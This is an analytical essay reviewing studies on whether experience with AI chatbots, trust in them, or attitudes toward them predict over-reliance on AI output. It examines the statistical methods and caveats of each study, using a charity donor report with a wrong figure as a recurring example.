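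People can revise a text with Claude without checking its accuracy. The man at the charity could ask for a warmer opening, a shorter second paragraph and a different title, and still send out the wrong number of families. In a separate study of coding with and without AI help, Anthropic quizzed participants on the skills involved. People who repeatedly turned to the AI to fix bugs scored 24 percent, the lowest among six ways of using it. People who had the AI generate code and then worked to understand it scored 86 percent, the highest. The quiz measured understanding rather than the ability to catch errors, but it shows that a person can have a long exchange with an AI and still know little about the result.

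### Success rates within the same task

Claude judged 73.1 percent of long-term users' conversations successful, compared with 66.7 percent for newer users. The gap is 6.4 percentage points, or about 10 percent in relative terms, and Anthropic's summary gives the relative figure. To see whether simple differences between the groups could explain the gap, the researchers used regressions, which estimate how strongly one factor goes with an outcome while holding others fixed.

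| What the comparison holds fixed | Advantage of long-term users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| The task | About 3 points |
| The task, the Claude model, the kind of use and the country | About 4 points |

The raw gap in the regressions is somewhat smaller than 6.4 points, perhaps because Anthropic ran them on more detailed records than it used for the averages.

Anthropic compared people only within the same narrow type of request, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, to remove any advantage that long-term users get from bringing Claude easier work. The gap fell from about 5 points to 3, so roughly two-fifths of it came from the mix of tasks. This is a little surprising, because long-term users bring more complex requests and Claude generally does worse on complex work. In the November data, Claude rated 78 percent of requests about managing everyday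 life as successful but only 61 percent of software requests. The fall suggests that long-term users' tasks nevertheless suited Claude better on balance.

The last comparison also controls for Claude model, type of use (work, coursework or personal) and country. The gap rose slightly, to about 4 points. A gap can grow when added controls remove a disadvantage. For example, if long-term users have more work conversations, and those succeed less often, long-term users will look better once the researchers compare work only with work.

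Comparisons that hold the model fixed would also miss any skill people gain through practice at choosing the right model for a task. People evidently match the model to the task to some extent, since paying Claude users chose Opus, the most capable model, for 55 percent of computing tasks but only 45 percent of educational ones.

An advantage of 3 or 4 percentage points means one extra success in every 25 to 33 conversations. This is modest, but the factors Anthropic controlled for don't explain it. Within the same narrow task, long-term users may write better requests, as the learning view predicts. They may also have slightly different problems or know more about the subject.

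### What counts as success

Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and judge whether Claude had completed the task. The researchers did not ask users whether they got what they wanted, or look at what users did with the output. They compared Claude's judgments with a human's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They describe the measure as "directionally accurate", which means it should separate better conversations from worse ones on average but may be wrong about any one conversation.

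A conversation can therefore count as a success even if it contains an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed. For example, the donor report said 4,200 families instead of 2,400, but the transcript contains a clear request, a fluent draft and perhaps a word of thanks. The correct number is in the charity's accounts, which Claude has never seen. If the newcomer had spotted the mistake and complained, her conversation would have looked less successful than her colleague's, at least until Claude corrected it.

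If long-term users had become careless, they would complain less about wrong output, which could raise their success rate. But experienced users may also notice more faults and say so, which could lower it. We can't tell from the success rate alone which of these happened.

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if the model rated it favourably and there was at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Among sessions in which people in software jobs produced code, the model rated 89 percent as at least partly successful, but only 34 percent were verified successes.

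Missing evidence explains only some of that difference, because the strict measure also leaves out partial successes. A session can also go well without a test or a thank-you. Even so, the share of sessions counted as successful depends heavily on how much proof researchers ask for. The comparison of newer and long-term users on Claude.ai has no strict measure to check it against. A user's confirmation wouldn't prove that a session succeeded either, since the man at the charity would have confirmed that his draft was fine.

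### Who signed up early, and who stayed

Anthropic compared different people during the same week and did not follow anyone from their first month to their seventh, so even a perfect measure of success would not show that long-term users had improved.

People who get poor results from Claude are presumably more likely to stop using it, and the sample includes nobody who had stopped. This is called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 77 percent of their conversations while the other half succeed in 57 percent. Their average is 67 percent. Six months later, 40 of the more successful half are still using Claude, but only 10 of the others. If everyone who remains has the same number of conversations, the average is now 73 percent, although nobody has become better at using Claude. The 6-point increase in this made-up example is almost exactly the gap in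 Anthropic's raw figures.

Early adopters may also have differed from later ones when they signed up. Anthropic mentions that many may have been programmers. Its data provide some slight evidence of such a difference, since the schooling needed to understand a user's requests rose by almost a year for each additional year since they signed up. Practice may lead people to write more sophisticated requests, but it seems more likely that well-educated people with technical jobs started using Claude first. Anthropic also found in its Claude Code study that people who know more about a task's subject succeed more often.

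Business Data Solutions argues that the full set of controls counts against this explanation. But the controls account only for differences between early and late users in their tasks, models, kinds of use and countries. An accountant and a student in the same country can ask the same model for the same kind of company valuation, and the regressions treat them as alike. If the accountant signed up earlier, her knowledge of accounting will look like experience with Claude.

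Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says it can't yet separate them from learning. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells subscriptions and benefits if customers believe they will get more out of its product the longer they stay. Anthropic published the main objections along with its figures, and the figures shouldn't be dismissed because of that interest, but a similar result from someone else would make them more convincing.

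Some accounts of the report omit or play down its caveats. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Peter McCrory, one of the report's lead authors, said that someone who treats Claude like a search bar "gets very different results six months later" after realising that it works differently. He was describing a change in one person, which the study did not observe. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* concludes that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice, although it later mentions that early adopters were probably more technical to begin with.

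Learning by doing is still a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, since months of use probably teach people something about how to phrase a request. But the same figures could arise with little or no learning. Even if people did become better at getting Claude to complete tasks, that would not show that they had become better at noticing its mistakes.

### Recognising AI-written text

If people learn from using a tool, they should at least learn to recognise its output. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this with 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half to match the titles of those articles. Readers labelled each article as human or AI and explained why. Nobody told them which answers were wrong.

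On the first 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, recognised 56.7 percent of the AI articles. They also mistook about 52 percent of the human articles for AI, so they did little better than guessing. Five people who often used the models for writing recognised 92.7 percent of the AI articles and mistook 3.3 percent of the human ones for AI. The two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5.

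Only the frequent users went on to the other 240 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on just one of the 300 articles.

The difference is very large, but it comes from nine people. One frequent user in the original group of five readers did almost perfectly, so Russell and colleagues looked for four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well on the same articles, so the result doesn't depend on one gifted reader. But the frequent users used AI for jobs such as editing and copywriting, and skill with prose may have helped them as much as their experience with ChatGPT.

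Their knowledge could also go out of date. One of the five recognised 93.3 percent of paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, but only 16.7 percent of articles by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none when the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. This reader took contractions and slang as evidence of a human author, and the newer model used both. Someone who has learned where one version of a chatbot makes mistakes could be similarly misled by the next version.

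Other studies have found that people are poor at recognising AI text, though most of these studies tested different groups of people. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones. In another, licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from expert advice. These participants had expertise in teaching or therapy, but not necessarily in using AI, so their results don't contradict those of Russell and colleagues. But they suggest that knowing a subject is not enough to recognise AI writing about it.

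Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI news texts from human ones. They asked participants how familiar they were with AI but give no results for the more familiar ones, so the study does not test whether frequent users do better. About 98 percent of the texts were AI-written, leaving very few human texts for comparison. They also found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, which would suggest that people learn quickly and then tire. But the reported figures are inconsistent, because 1,054 people judging at least five texts each, as the paper describes, would have made at least 5,270 judgments, not the 2,318 reported.

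Recognising AI text is a different skill from catching AI errors. A text can be obviously AI-written and entirely correct, or contain a false claim in prose that nobody would suspect. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, because their readers did not seem to use it much as a clue. The readers relied most often on vocabulary, such as the overuse of "crucial" and "testament", and on sentence structure. The man at the charity already knows that a chatbot wrote his draft, so he would learn nothing new by recognising its prose as AI-written.

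It is also easier to learn to recognise AI writing from everyday use than to learn to spot AI mistakes. Frequent users see thousands of chatbot replies and know that AI wrote all of them, but the replies that contain mistakes aren't labelled. To learn what those replies have in common, users have to check the facts or hear about the errors later. Someone who does neither could become very good at recognising ChatGPT's style without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

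The two skills may still overlap. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned quotations in 22.3 percent of their explanations, often because every expert in an article spoke in the same polished way. A reader who notices this might look up a quotation and discover that the chatbot invented it. Someone who recognises a chatbot's style in a colleague's unlabelled report might also check the report more carefully. Neither habit would help much with the number of families, because 4,200 looks no more suspicious than 2,400.

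## The view that a little experience is the riskiest amount

In the first two views, experience changes people steadily in one direction, towards carelessness or towards skill. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, argue that the direction reverses. In their account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with a little rely on it most, and people with a lot level off in between. If so, the riskiest person at the charity is someone who has had a dozen good drafts from a chatbot and has not yet caught it inventing a source, rather than a newcomer or a colleague who has used one every day for years.

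Horowitz and Kahn, who study international security, explain each part of the curve. People tend to fear or reject technology they know nothing about, so complete beginners turn down even good advice. People with a little knowledge are in what psychologists call a "beginner's bubble", where they know enough to feel that they understand AI but not enough to know its limits. They may not know, for example, that a chatbot may credit a real author with an article that doesn't exist. People with a lot of background know both when AI is useful and when to check it, so they should rely on it about as much as its accuracy justifies.

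### Friend or enemy aircraft

To test this, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and Sweden. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail in a picture whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. Then they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

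In most rounds, after the participant gave a first answer, a supposed team member offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. In about one round in nine, there was no recommendation and the first answer was final. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had finished its testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its recommendation was right.

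On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Because of the random assignment, the advice was also right only about half the time, even when it came from an AI that had supposedly been tested extensively.

### Background in AI, and the size of the curve

Horowitz and Kahn used participants' answers to questions after the task to build a three-part index of AI background, running from 0 to 1. The table gives each part's weight and the estimated share of AI-advised rounds in which people changed their answer.

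| | Weight | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing about, following or studying AI) | 2/5 | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 2/5 | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 1/5 | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four estimates rise and then fall, as the theory predicts, but the total rise is only five extra changes of answer per 100 rounds. That is slightly more than the difference between women and men or between harder and easier pictures, each about 3.5 points.

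Two people can also reach the same score in very different ways. Someone with half marks for familiarity and experience and none for knowledge scores 0.40, as does someone with full marks for knowledge, half marks for familiarity and no experience.

Even the experience part differs greatly from what a chatbot user would call experience with AI tools. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), who reused the questions in a follow-up study, list them in *What is Human in Judgment?* The questions cover programming and nine applications, including search engines, translation websites, film recommendations and self-driving cars. An application counted only if the person had used it *and* believed that it used AI, so someone who searched the web every day without knowing it involved AI got no credit for it. The original survey dates from 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, so hardly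 anyone in the sample can have had months of daily practice with a chatbot like today's.

When Horowitz and Kahn (2024) published the study in *International Studies Quarterly*, they kept the same weights and the same conclusion.

### Few people at the top of the scale

To let the estimate bend, Horowitz and Kahn put both the index and its square into a regression. With everything else fixed, the logarithm of the odds of changing an answer shifts by

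1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

This expression is largest when the index is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the scores lay below about 0.31, so most participants were on the rising side of the curve. The falling side is based on a small minority of participants, and even fewer were real experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

The 16 percent at the end of the curve is the estimate for an index of 1, but the highest score anyone in the study reached was 0.86. At 0.86, the same equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background.

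A regression with a squared term can also show a fall that isn't real. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed that the squared term is often significant when the true relation rises steeply and then flattens without falling. A quadratic curve can't stay flat, so if it bends to fit the early part of the data, it has to go down later.

In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a study of 188 workers, which had reported that creativity was highest at moderate AI use. About 38 percent of the workers were at the bottom of the seven-point usage scale and fewer than 10 percent were at the top. The downturn among heavy users disappeared when he removed the light users from the data, which should not happen if heavy users were less creative.

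He recommends fitting one straight line to the low scores and another to the high scores, and accepting a curve only if the lines slope in opposite directions and each slope is statistically significant. The creativity study's data failed this test (p = 0.81). Horowitz and Kahn don't report such a test, and their scores bunch at the low end in the same way. They do have some independent support for a fall, because the raw averages also decline among people who score above 0.31. But those averages peak at a score of about 0.2, half the score at which the fitted curve peaks, so the point where "a little" background becomes "a lot" is very uncertain.

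The regression also leaves out about a third of the AI-advised rounds, apparently because those participants had no score for political views or for trust in AI. Participants could answer "I don't know" to the trust questions, and those who knew least about AI may have done so most often. If so, the regression leaves out some of the people that the low end of the curve is supposed to describe.

### Changing an answer is not a mistake

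The curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance, while the claim about risk concerns over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn interpret a 20 percent rate of changing answers among people with no background as aversion to AI, and a 16 percent rate among people with the most background as appropriate reliance. The rates alone can't support both readings, because 16 percent is even less reliance than 20 percent. Both could be right only if the people with the most background changed their answers in better-chosen cases.

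The most direct support for the idea that AI background helps people use advice well is in an appendix to the 2023 paper. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. But the measure leaves out the answers people kept, and it depends on how good their first answers were. If the advice is right half the time, a person whose first answers are wrong 70 percent of the time would score 70 percent by switching at random, because the advice would be right in most disagreements.

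Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curve only to rounds with AI advice, although they also had about 40,000 rounds with advice from a supposed human analyst. If people in the middle of the index also changed their answers more often for the human analyst, their beliefs about AI could not explain the pattern. They may have been more open to advice from any source.

### Are beginners really wary?

Other research casts doubt on the low end of the curve. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, most of which tested people's knowledge of AI and asked how much they used it or wanted to. People who knew less were generally keener on using it. They were more likely to find AI magical, even though they also thought it less capable and feared it more. *Guided By AI* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which users with low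 AI literacy chose medical treatments that matched an AI's suggestion more often than other users did.

The type of task may explain the conflict. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it when a task seemed to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. When it did not, people who knew more were keener. Sorting aircraft by wing shape is probably the second type of task, so the rise that Horowitz and Kahn found at the low end fits this pattern. Writing a warm letter to a donor is probably the first type, so the least knowledgeable person at the charity might be the most eager to use a chatbot for it. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, though, and people who are eager to use it may still check what it produces.

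### Is it the Dunning–Kruger effect?

Horowitz and Kahn call their curve a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the classic effect, people with the least skill overestimate themselves the most, but on this curve people with the least background are cautious. The beginner's bubble is a closer match. People in the middle did change their answers more often, but it is a guess that they were overconfident, because the survey did not ask participants how well they thought they understood AI.

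Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews research on AI and self-assessment and argues that the Dunning–Kruger comparison is too crude. Koch cites He and colleagues, who found that people who overrated their own performance relied on AI too little, and Fernandes and colleagues, who found that the usual gap between weak and strong performers disappeared when people used ChatGPT. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) adds that people may also underestimate the AI, feel superior to it and ignore its advice. Overconfident beginners could therefore rely on AI too little or too much, depending on whether they overrate their ability to identify aircraft or their understanding of the AI.

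Koch proposes tracking four things separately: the quality of the output, the person's understanding, their opinion of their own ability, and how accurate that opinion is. AI improves the output quickly, and people judge themselves by the output, so their opinion of themselves can rise while their understanding stays the same. A polished report might leave the man at the charity feeling that he knows the accounts. On this model, the danger shrinks when people have some other way to judge their work, such as expertise in the subject or feedback on mistakes. It doesn't pass automatically after the beginner's stage. This is a proposal rather than a tested theory, and Koch notes that the direct evidence comes mainly from law-school problems, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

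### Cadets at the peak

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the other group. After adjustment for other differences, cadets followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the other group.

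(The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of cases. That figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who simply kept it, because the number of cases is about the same as the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind.)

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better partly because they were further along the curve. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index and the comparison group 0.25. But the original curve peaks at 0.42, so the cadets were almost exactly at the point where people should change their answers most. The follow-up weighted the three parts of the index equally and counted technical degrees as experience, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the original ones, but using the original weights only lowers the cadets' average to about 0.39.

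Something else must explain most of the difference. The cadets had military training, took the survey three years later and were much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the others. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores but not for every other difference between the cadets and the others.

In the same analysis, AI background had no clear relation to following wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). Kahn and colleagues tested only for a straight-line relation, so this result doesn't refute the curve.

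### How a straight line can hide a curve

Suppose 100 people have no experience with AI, 100 have a little and 100 have a lot, and they follow wrong advice 20, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The linear correlation between experience and over-reliance is zero, even though the middle group follows wrong advice most often. A researcher who recruited only the first two groups would correctly find that over-reliance increases with experience among the people studied, while one who recruited only the last two would correctly find that it decreases.

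As Simonsohn points out, a straight line still gives a fair estimate of the average slope. A flat line from a large study is therefore good evidence against a steady rise or fall in reliance across its participants, but not against a hump in the middle. Researchers who found no relation between months of AI use and reliance could check for a hump by fitting separate lines to their lighter and heavier users, if they recruited enough of both.

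## The view that attitude matters more than experience

On this view, how much people rely on AI depends mainly on what they think of it, and hardly at all on how often they have used it. Two people at the charity have both used a chatbot every day for a year, but one assumes it makes mistakes and checks its drafts against the accounts before she sends them, while the other assumes it is right and sends its drafts unchanged.

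Supporting this view requires evidence that use of AI barely predicts reliance and that attitudes do predict it. The first claim is hard to establish because a study can fail to find a relation that exists.

### Frequent users follow advice about as often as others

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 397 Americans answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing advice from ChatGPT. The researchers prepared the advice in advance and made it right about half the time on the logic questions. Participants also reported how often they used chatbots, from never to daily.

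How often people used AI tools was almost unrelated to whether they switched to the advice on the logic questions (r = 0.02) or how far they moved towards it on the jars (r = 0.06). Frequent users were slightly more likely to call the advice accurate (r = 0.14) and helpful (r = 0.13), and both correlations were statistically significant.

These tests count all reliance, so frequent users could still be like Anna and other users like Ben, with frequent users switching just as often but getting better results. The findings therefore count against the idea that frequent users accept more of the AI's advice, but not against the idea that they are better at choosing which advice to accept.

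*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) does separate right advice from wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option science questions with help from a simulated AI that was right 71 percent of the time. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| How often participants used AI | Switched to the AI's answer | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
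|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week or more | 43.4% | 29.9% | 43.5% |
| About once a month | 41.7% | 28.9% | 41.4% |
| Never | 41.8% | 26.9% | 44.8% |

Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that people relied on the AI to a similar degree whatever their experience. But over-reliance rose with use, and was 3 percentage points higher among those who used AI most than among those who used it least, as one would expect if experience made people careless. The paper doesn't report group sizes or a significance test.

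The groups were almost certainly too small to reliably detect a difference between 26.9 and 29.9 percent, which would take about 3,500 cases of wrong advice in each group. Each participant would have seen only about six cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong, so each group would need roughly 600 people. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited 30 people for each condition of their science experiments.

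### How to read a null result

A null result is a test that finds no statistically significant relation. It may mean that there is no relation, or that the sample was too small to reveal one. For correlations, a simple formula shows how small is too small:

smallest correlation a study can reliably detect ≈ 2.8 ÷ √(n − 3)

An estimate of a weak correlation from n independent observations has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3). The estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual significance threshold. For a study to pass it 80 percent of the time, the true correlation has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84).

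With the 397 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the smallest reliably detectable correlation is 2.8 ÷ √394, or 0.14. But each person answered two questions per task, and the paper does not report whether n is the number of people or the number of answers. It must be the number of answers, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.1 for a correlation of 0.06. That fits 700 to 800 observations, whereas 397 would give a p-value of about 0.23.

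The smallest correlation the study could reliably detect is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.14. It would be 0.10 if all 794 answers were independent, but they aren't fully independent, because someone who follows the advice on one jar will probably follow it on the other.

Even a correlation of 0.10 can reflect a difference that matters. Suppose half the participants are heavy users and half are light users, and people switch to the advice half the time overall. With a correlation of 0.10, heavy users would switch 55 percent of the time and light users 45 percent. The study could easily have missed a gap somewhat smaller than that.

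Even if every answer counts as independent, the result for the jars is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.01 to 0.13. That rules out a strong relation between frequency of use and reliance on this task, but not a weak one. The result doesn't clearly conflict with the correlation of 0.16 that Colombatto and colleagues found between frequency of use and closeness to the advice, because that estimate also had a wide margin of error.

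Two answers are also a crude measure of how much a person tends to rely on AI. Someone who usually follows advice may happen to know the answer to one question and misread the other. Such accidents weaken correlations, so use may be more strongly related to people's general tendency to rely on AI than to their individual answers.

Who takes part matters as well. About 30 percent of participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* rarely or never used chatbots, so the study had a reasonable number of light users to compare with the rest. If nearly everyone in a sample uses AI already, the comparison between newcomers and experienced users largely disappears. Halving the spread in usage roughly halves a weak correlation, and researchers then need about four times as many people to detect it. (A correlation near zero can also hide a hump in the middle.)

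All these participants were also using an unfamiliar tool, so habits they had learned with their own chatbot may not have carried over.

### Trust and reliance rise together

In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, trust in the AI predicted reliance much better than frequency of use did. Some participants answered science questions, and others, who were doctors, diagnosed fictitious patients. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then looked at what they did on the next question.

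The doctors over-relied on the AI more when their trust in it was high, accepting 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. They under-relied on it more when their trust was low, rejecting 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

The paper also reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switch rate, but these aren't comparable with the 0.02 and 0.06 for frequency of use. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped answers by trust rating and correlated the averages of the groups, which removes most of the randomness in individual answers. A modest relation between individual ratings and answers can therefore produce a correlation of 0.9 between averages.

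Experience also partly shaped trust in these experiments, since participants saw after every question whether the AI had been right. Someone who knows little science has good reason both to trust the AI and to switch to its answers, so in that case trust may predict reliance without causing it.

### Attitudes a week before the task

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans about their attitudes to AI and automation, using six questions. A week later, they invited the same people to do what looked like an unrelated job, checking greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

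Of the 2,784 people who did the task, 1,230 had taken the survey. Among these, people with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Because people took the survey first, their performance on the task could not have influenced the attitudes they reported.

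One of the errors was much like the charity's, where 4,200 was written instead of 2,400. Participants caught 82 percent of typing errors such as confused digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. They had the correct figures on the screen, though, while the man at the charity would have to open the accounts to find them.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. Some demographic differences were also significant. For example, men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger people. The researchers didn't test whether attitudes predict performance better than all the demographic characteristics combined. More importantly, they didn't include people's use of AI in their analysis, so the study can't show that attitude matters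 more than experience.

The study by Beck and colleagues includes one test of experience. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no detectable difference to how people judged the next seven, though three figures give people very little experience. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh.

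The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI was wrong. They caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so a general tendency to answer "incorrect" helped them.

Suppose a sceptic catches 75 percent of errors and rejects 25 percent of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65 percent of errors and rejects 15 percent of correct figures. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 75 percent of them correctly and the enthusiast about 74 percent. If one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic still judges 75 percent correctly, but the enthusiast judges 84 percent correctly. The sceptic would still miss fewer errors, which may be what matters most to a charity reporting to its donors.

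### What trust and chatbot literacy predict

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with four options each, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants were free to check the answers by questioning the chatbot further, searching the web or consulting another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

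People varied widely in how much they checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199 people, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, so checking seems to have been more a personal habit than a response to a suspicious answer.

At the end, participants rated their agreement with four statements about trust, such as "AI chatbots are dependable". They also rated their familiarity with seven terms, including "hallucination" and "token", which Yazan and colleagues used as a measure of chatbot literacy. The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed with a rise of one standard deviation in trust or literacy. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

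| Outcome | Higher trust | Higher chatbot literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | Odds × 2.0 | No clear effect |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | Odds × 0.7 | Odds × 1.5 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was right | Odds × 1.7 | No clear effect |
| Visited a website other than an AI tool | Odds × 0.07 | No clear effect |
| Chose the right answer, all questions together | No clear effect | No clear effect |

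People who were more trusting checked less and accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones. Because the chatbot was right half the time, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Trust therefore predicted how much people relied on the chatbot, but not how well they did overall.

Yazan and colleagues' results only partly support their description of chatbot literacy as protection against over-reliance. People with higher literacy more often found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not clearly less likely to accept its wrong answer. Literacy may have helped people choose among the three options left after they rejected the chatbot's answer. It may also have made people slightly less likely to accept wrong answers, but the estimate, though in that direction, was too uncertain to count as evidence.

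The researchers call trust a prior attitude, but they measured it after the six questions. People who checked the chatbot's answers were more likely to find out that half were wrong, and may have trusted chatbots less as a result. One participant explained their distrust by writing that chatbots "were mostly wrong", which seems to refer to the answers in the experiment. Some of the link between low trust and checking may therefore exist because checking lowered trust. The survey by Beck and colleagues avoids this problem, although its questions were about AI in general rather than chatbots.

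### Experience may work through trust

The most serious objection to this view is that attitudes probably come partly from experience. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (r = 0.33). One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". If using a chatbot leads people to trust it, and trust leads them to accept its mistakes, then experience causes over-reliance, with trust as the mediator, even though trust is the better predictor.

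Controlling for a mediator hides the effect that passes through it. Suppose a study has 150 daily users, 100 of whom trust chatbots, and 150 occasional users, 50 of whom do. The correlation between use and trust is again 0.33. Suppose also that people who trust chatbots accept half of all wrong answers and the others accept a fifth, regardless of how often they use chatbots.

| | Daily users | Occasional users |
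|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by people who trust chatbots | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted by people who do not | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted by the whole group | 40% | 30% |

Daily users accept wrong answers 10 percentage points more often than occasional users. But a researcher who controls for trust, by comparing daily and occasional users with the same level of trust, finds no difference. If daily use made people trust the tools more, it would be a mistake to conclude that experience doesn't matter.

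The same table could also arise from selection, if people who already trust chatbots use them more. Controlling for trust would then correctly remove a misleading difference. The figures alone can't show whether trust came before use. The finding that exposure to advice raises people's confidence in an AI suggests that use accounts for at least some of the trust, but selection could easily account for much of the correlation too.

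Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their models because it correlated with both trust and literacy, and because they wanted to limit the number of variables. When two predictors overlap heavily, their effects are hard to separate, a problem statisticians call collinearity. But a correlation of 0.33 is a mild overlap, and in a model with only use and trust, it would widen the margins of error by about 6 percent.

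They could have fitted a model with frequency of use but not trust, then added trust to see how much any effect of use shrank. This would not have shown whether trust or frequent use came first, but it would have shown whether use had an effect for trust to explain. Their sample was not ideal for this, since 160 of the 199 participants used chatbots at least weekly and only one had never used them.

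An effect through trust would also be hard to detect in a study that measures only use and reliance. If use affects reliance only through trust, and both relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between use and reliance is the product of their correlations. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, frequent users' better opinion of the advice amounted to a correlation of about 0.13. Multiplying this by the 0.425 correlation between trust and following recommendations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives about 0.06, the same as the figure for the jars. A study would need around 2,600 people to detect a correlation that small reliably. With the stronger correlation of 0.33 between use and trust, the product would be 0.14, which the study had a good chance of detecting but did not find.

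The order of cause and effect would matter to a charity that let only sceptical staff check its AI drafts. Those staff will still be careful next year if attitudes are stable, but if daily use builds trust, they may gradually become as trusting as the colleague who sent out the 4,200.

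## Why experienced users might accept more: trust, iteration, effort or other goals

Suppose the charity's writing software logs which suggestions staff accept. Staff who have used it for a year accept 80 percent, and newcomers accept 60 percent. The charity can't tell from the log why experienced staff accept more, and whether it should worry depends on the reason.

### Explanations that fit the same log

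Experienced staff may trust the software too much, because its drafts read well and nobody has told them about the mistakes. Or their trust may be justified. If they have compared many drafts with the accounts and found wrong totals but never a wrong date, they can accept most of a page and check only the totals.

Some people accept a draft as a matter of routine and do the real work afterwards. A woman who accepts a whole draft and then spends an hour rewriting it in another program looks, in the log, exactly like the man who sends his unchanged. (Long-term users of Claude revised more than newer ones in Anthropic's data, so such a habit is plausible.)

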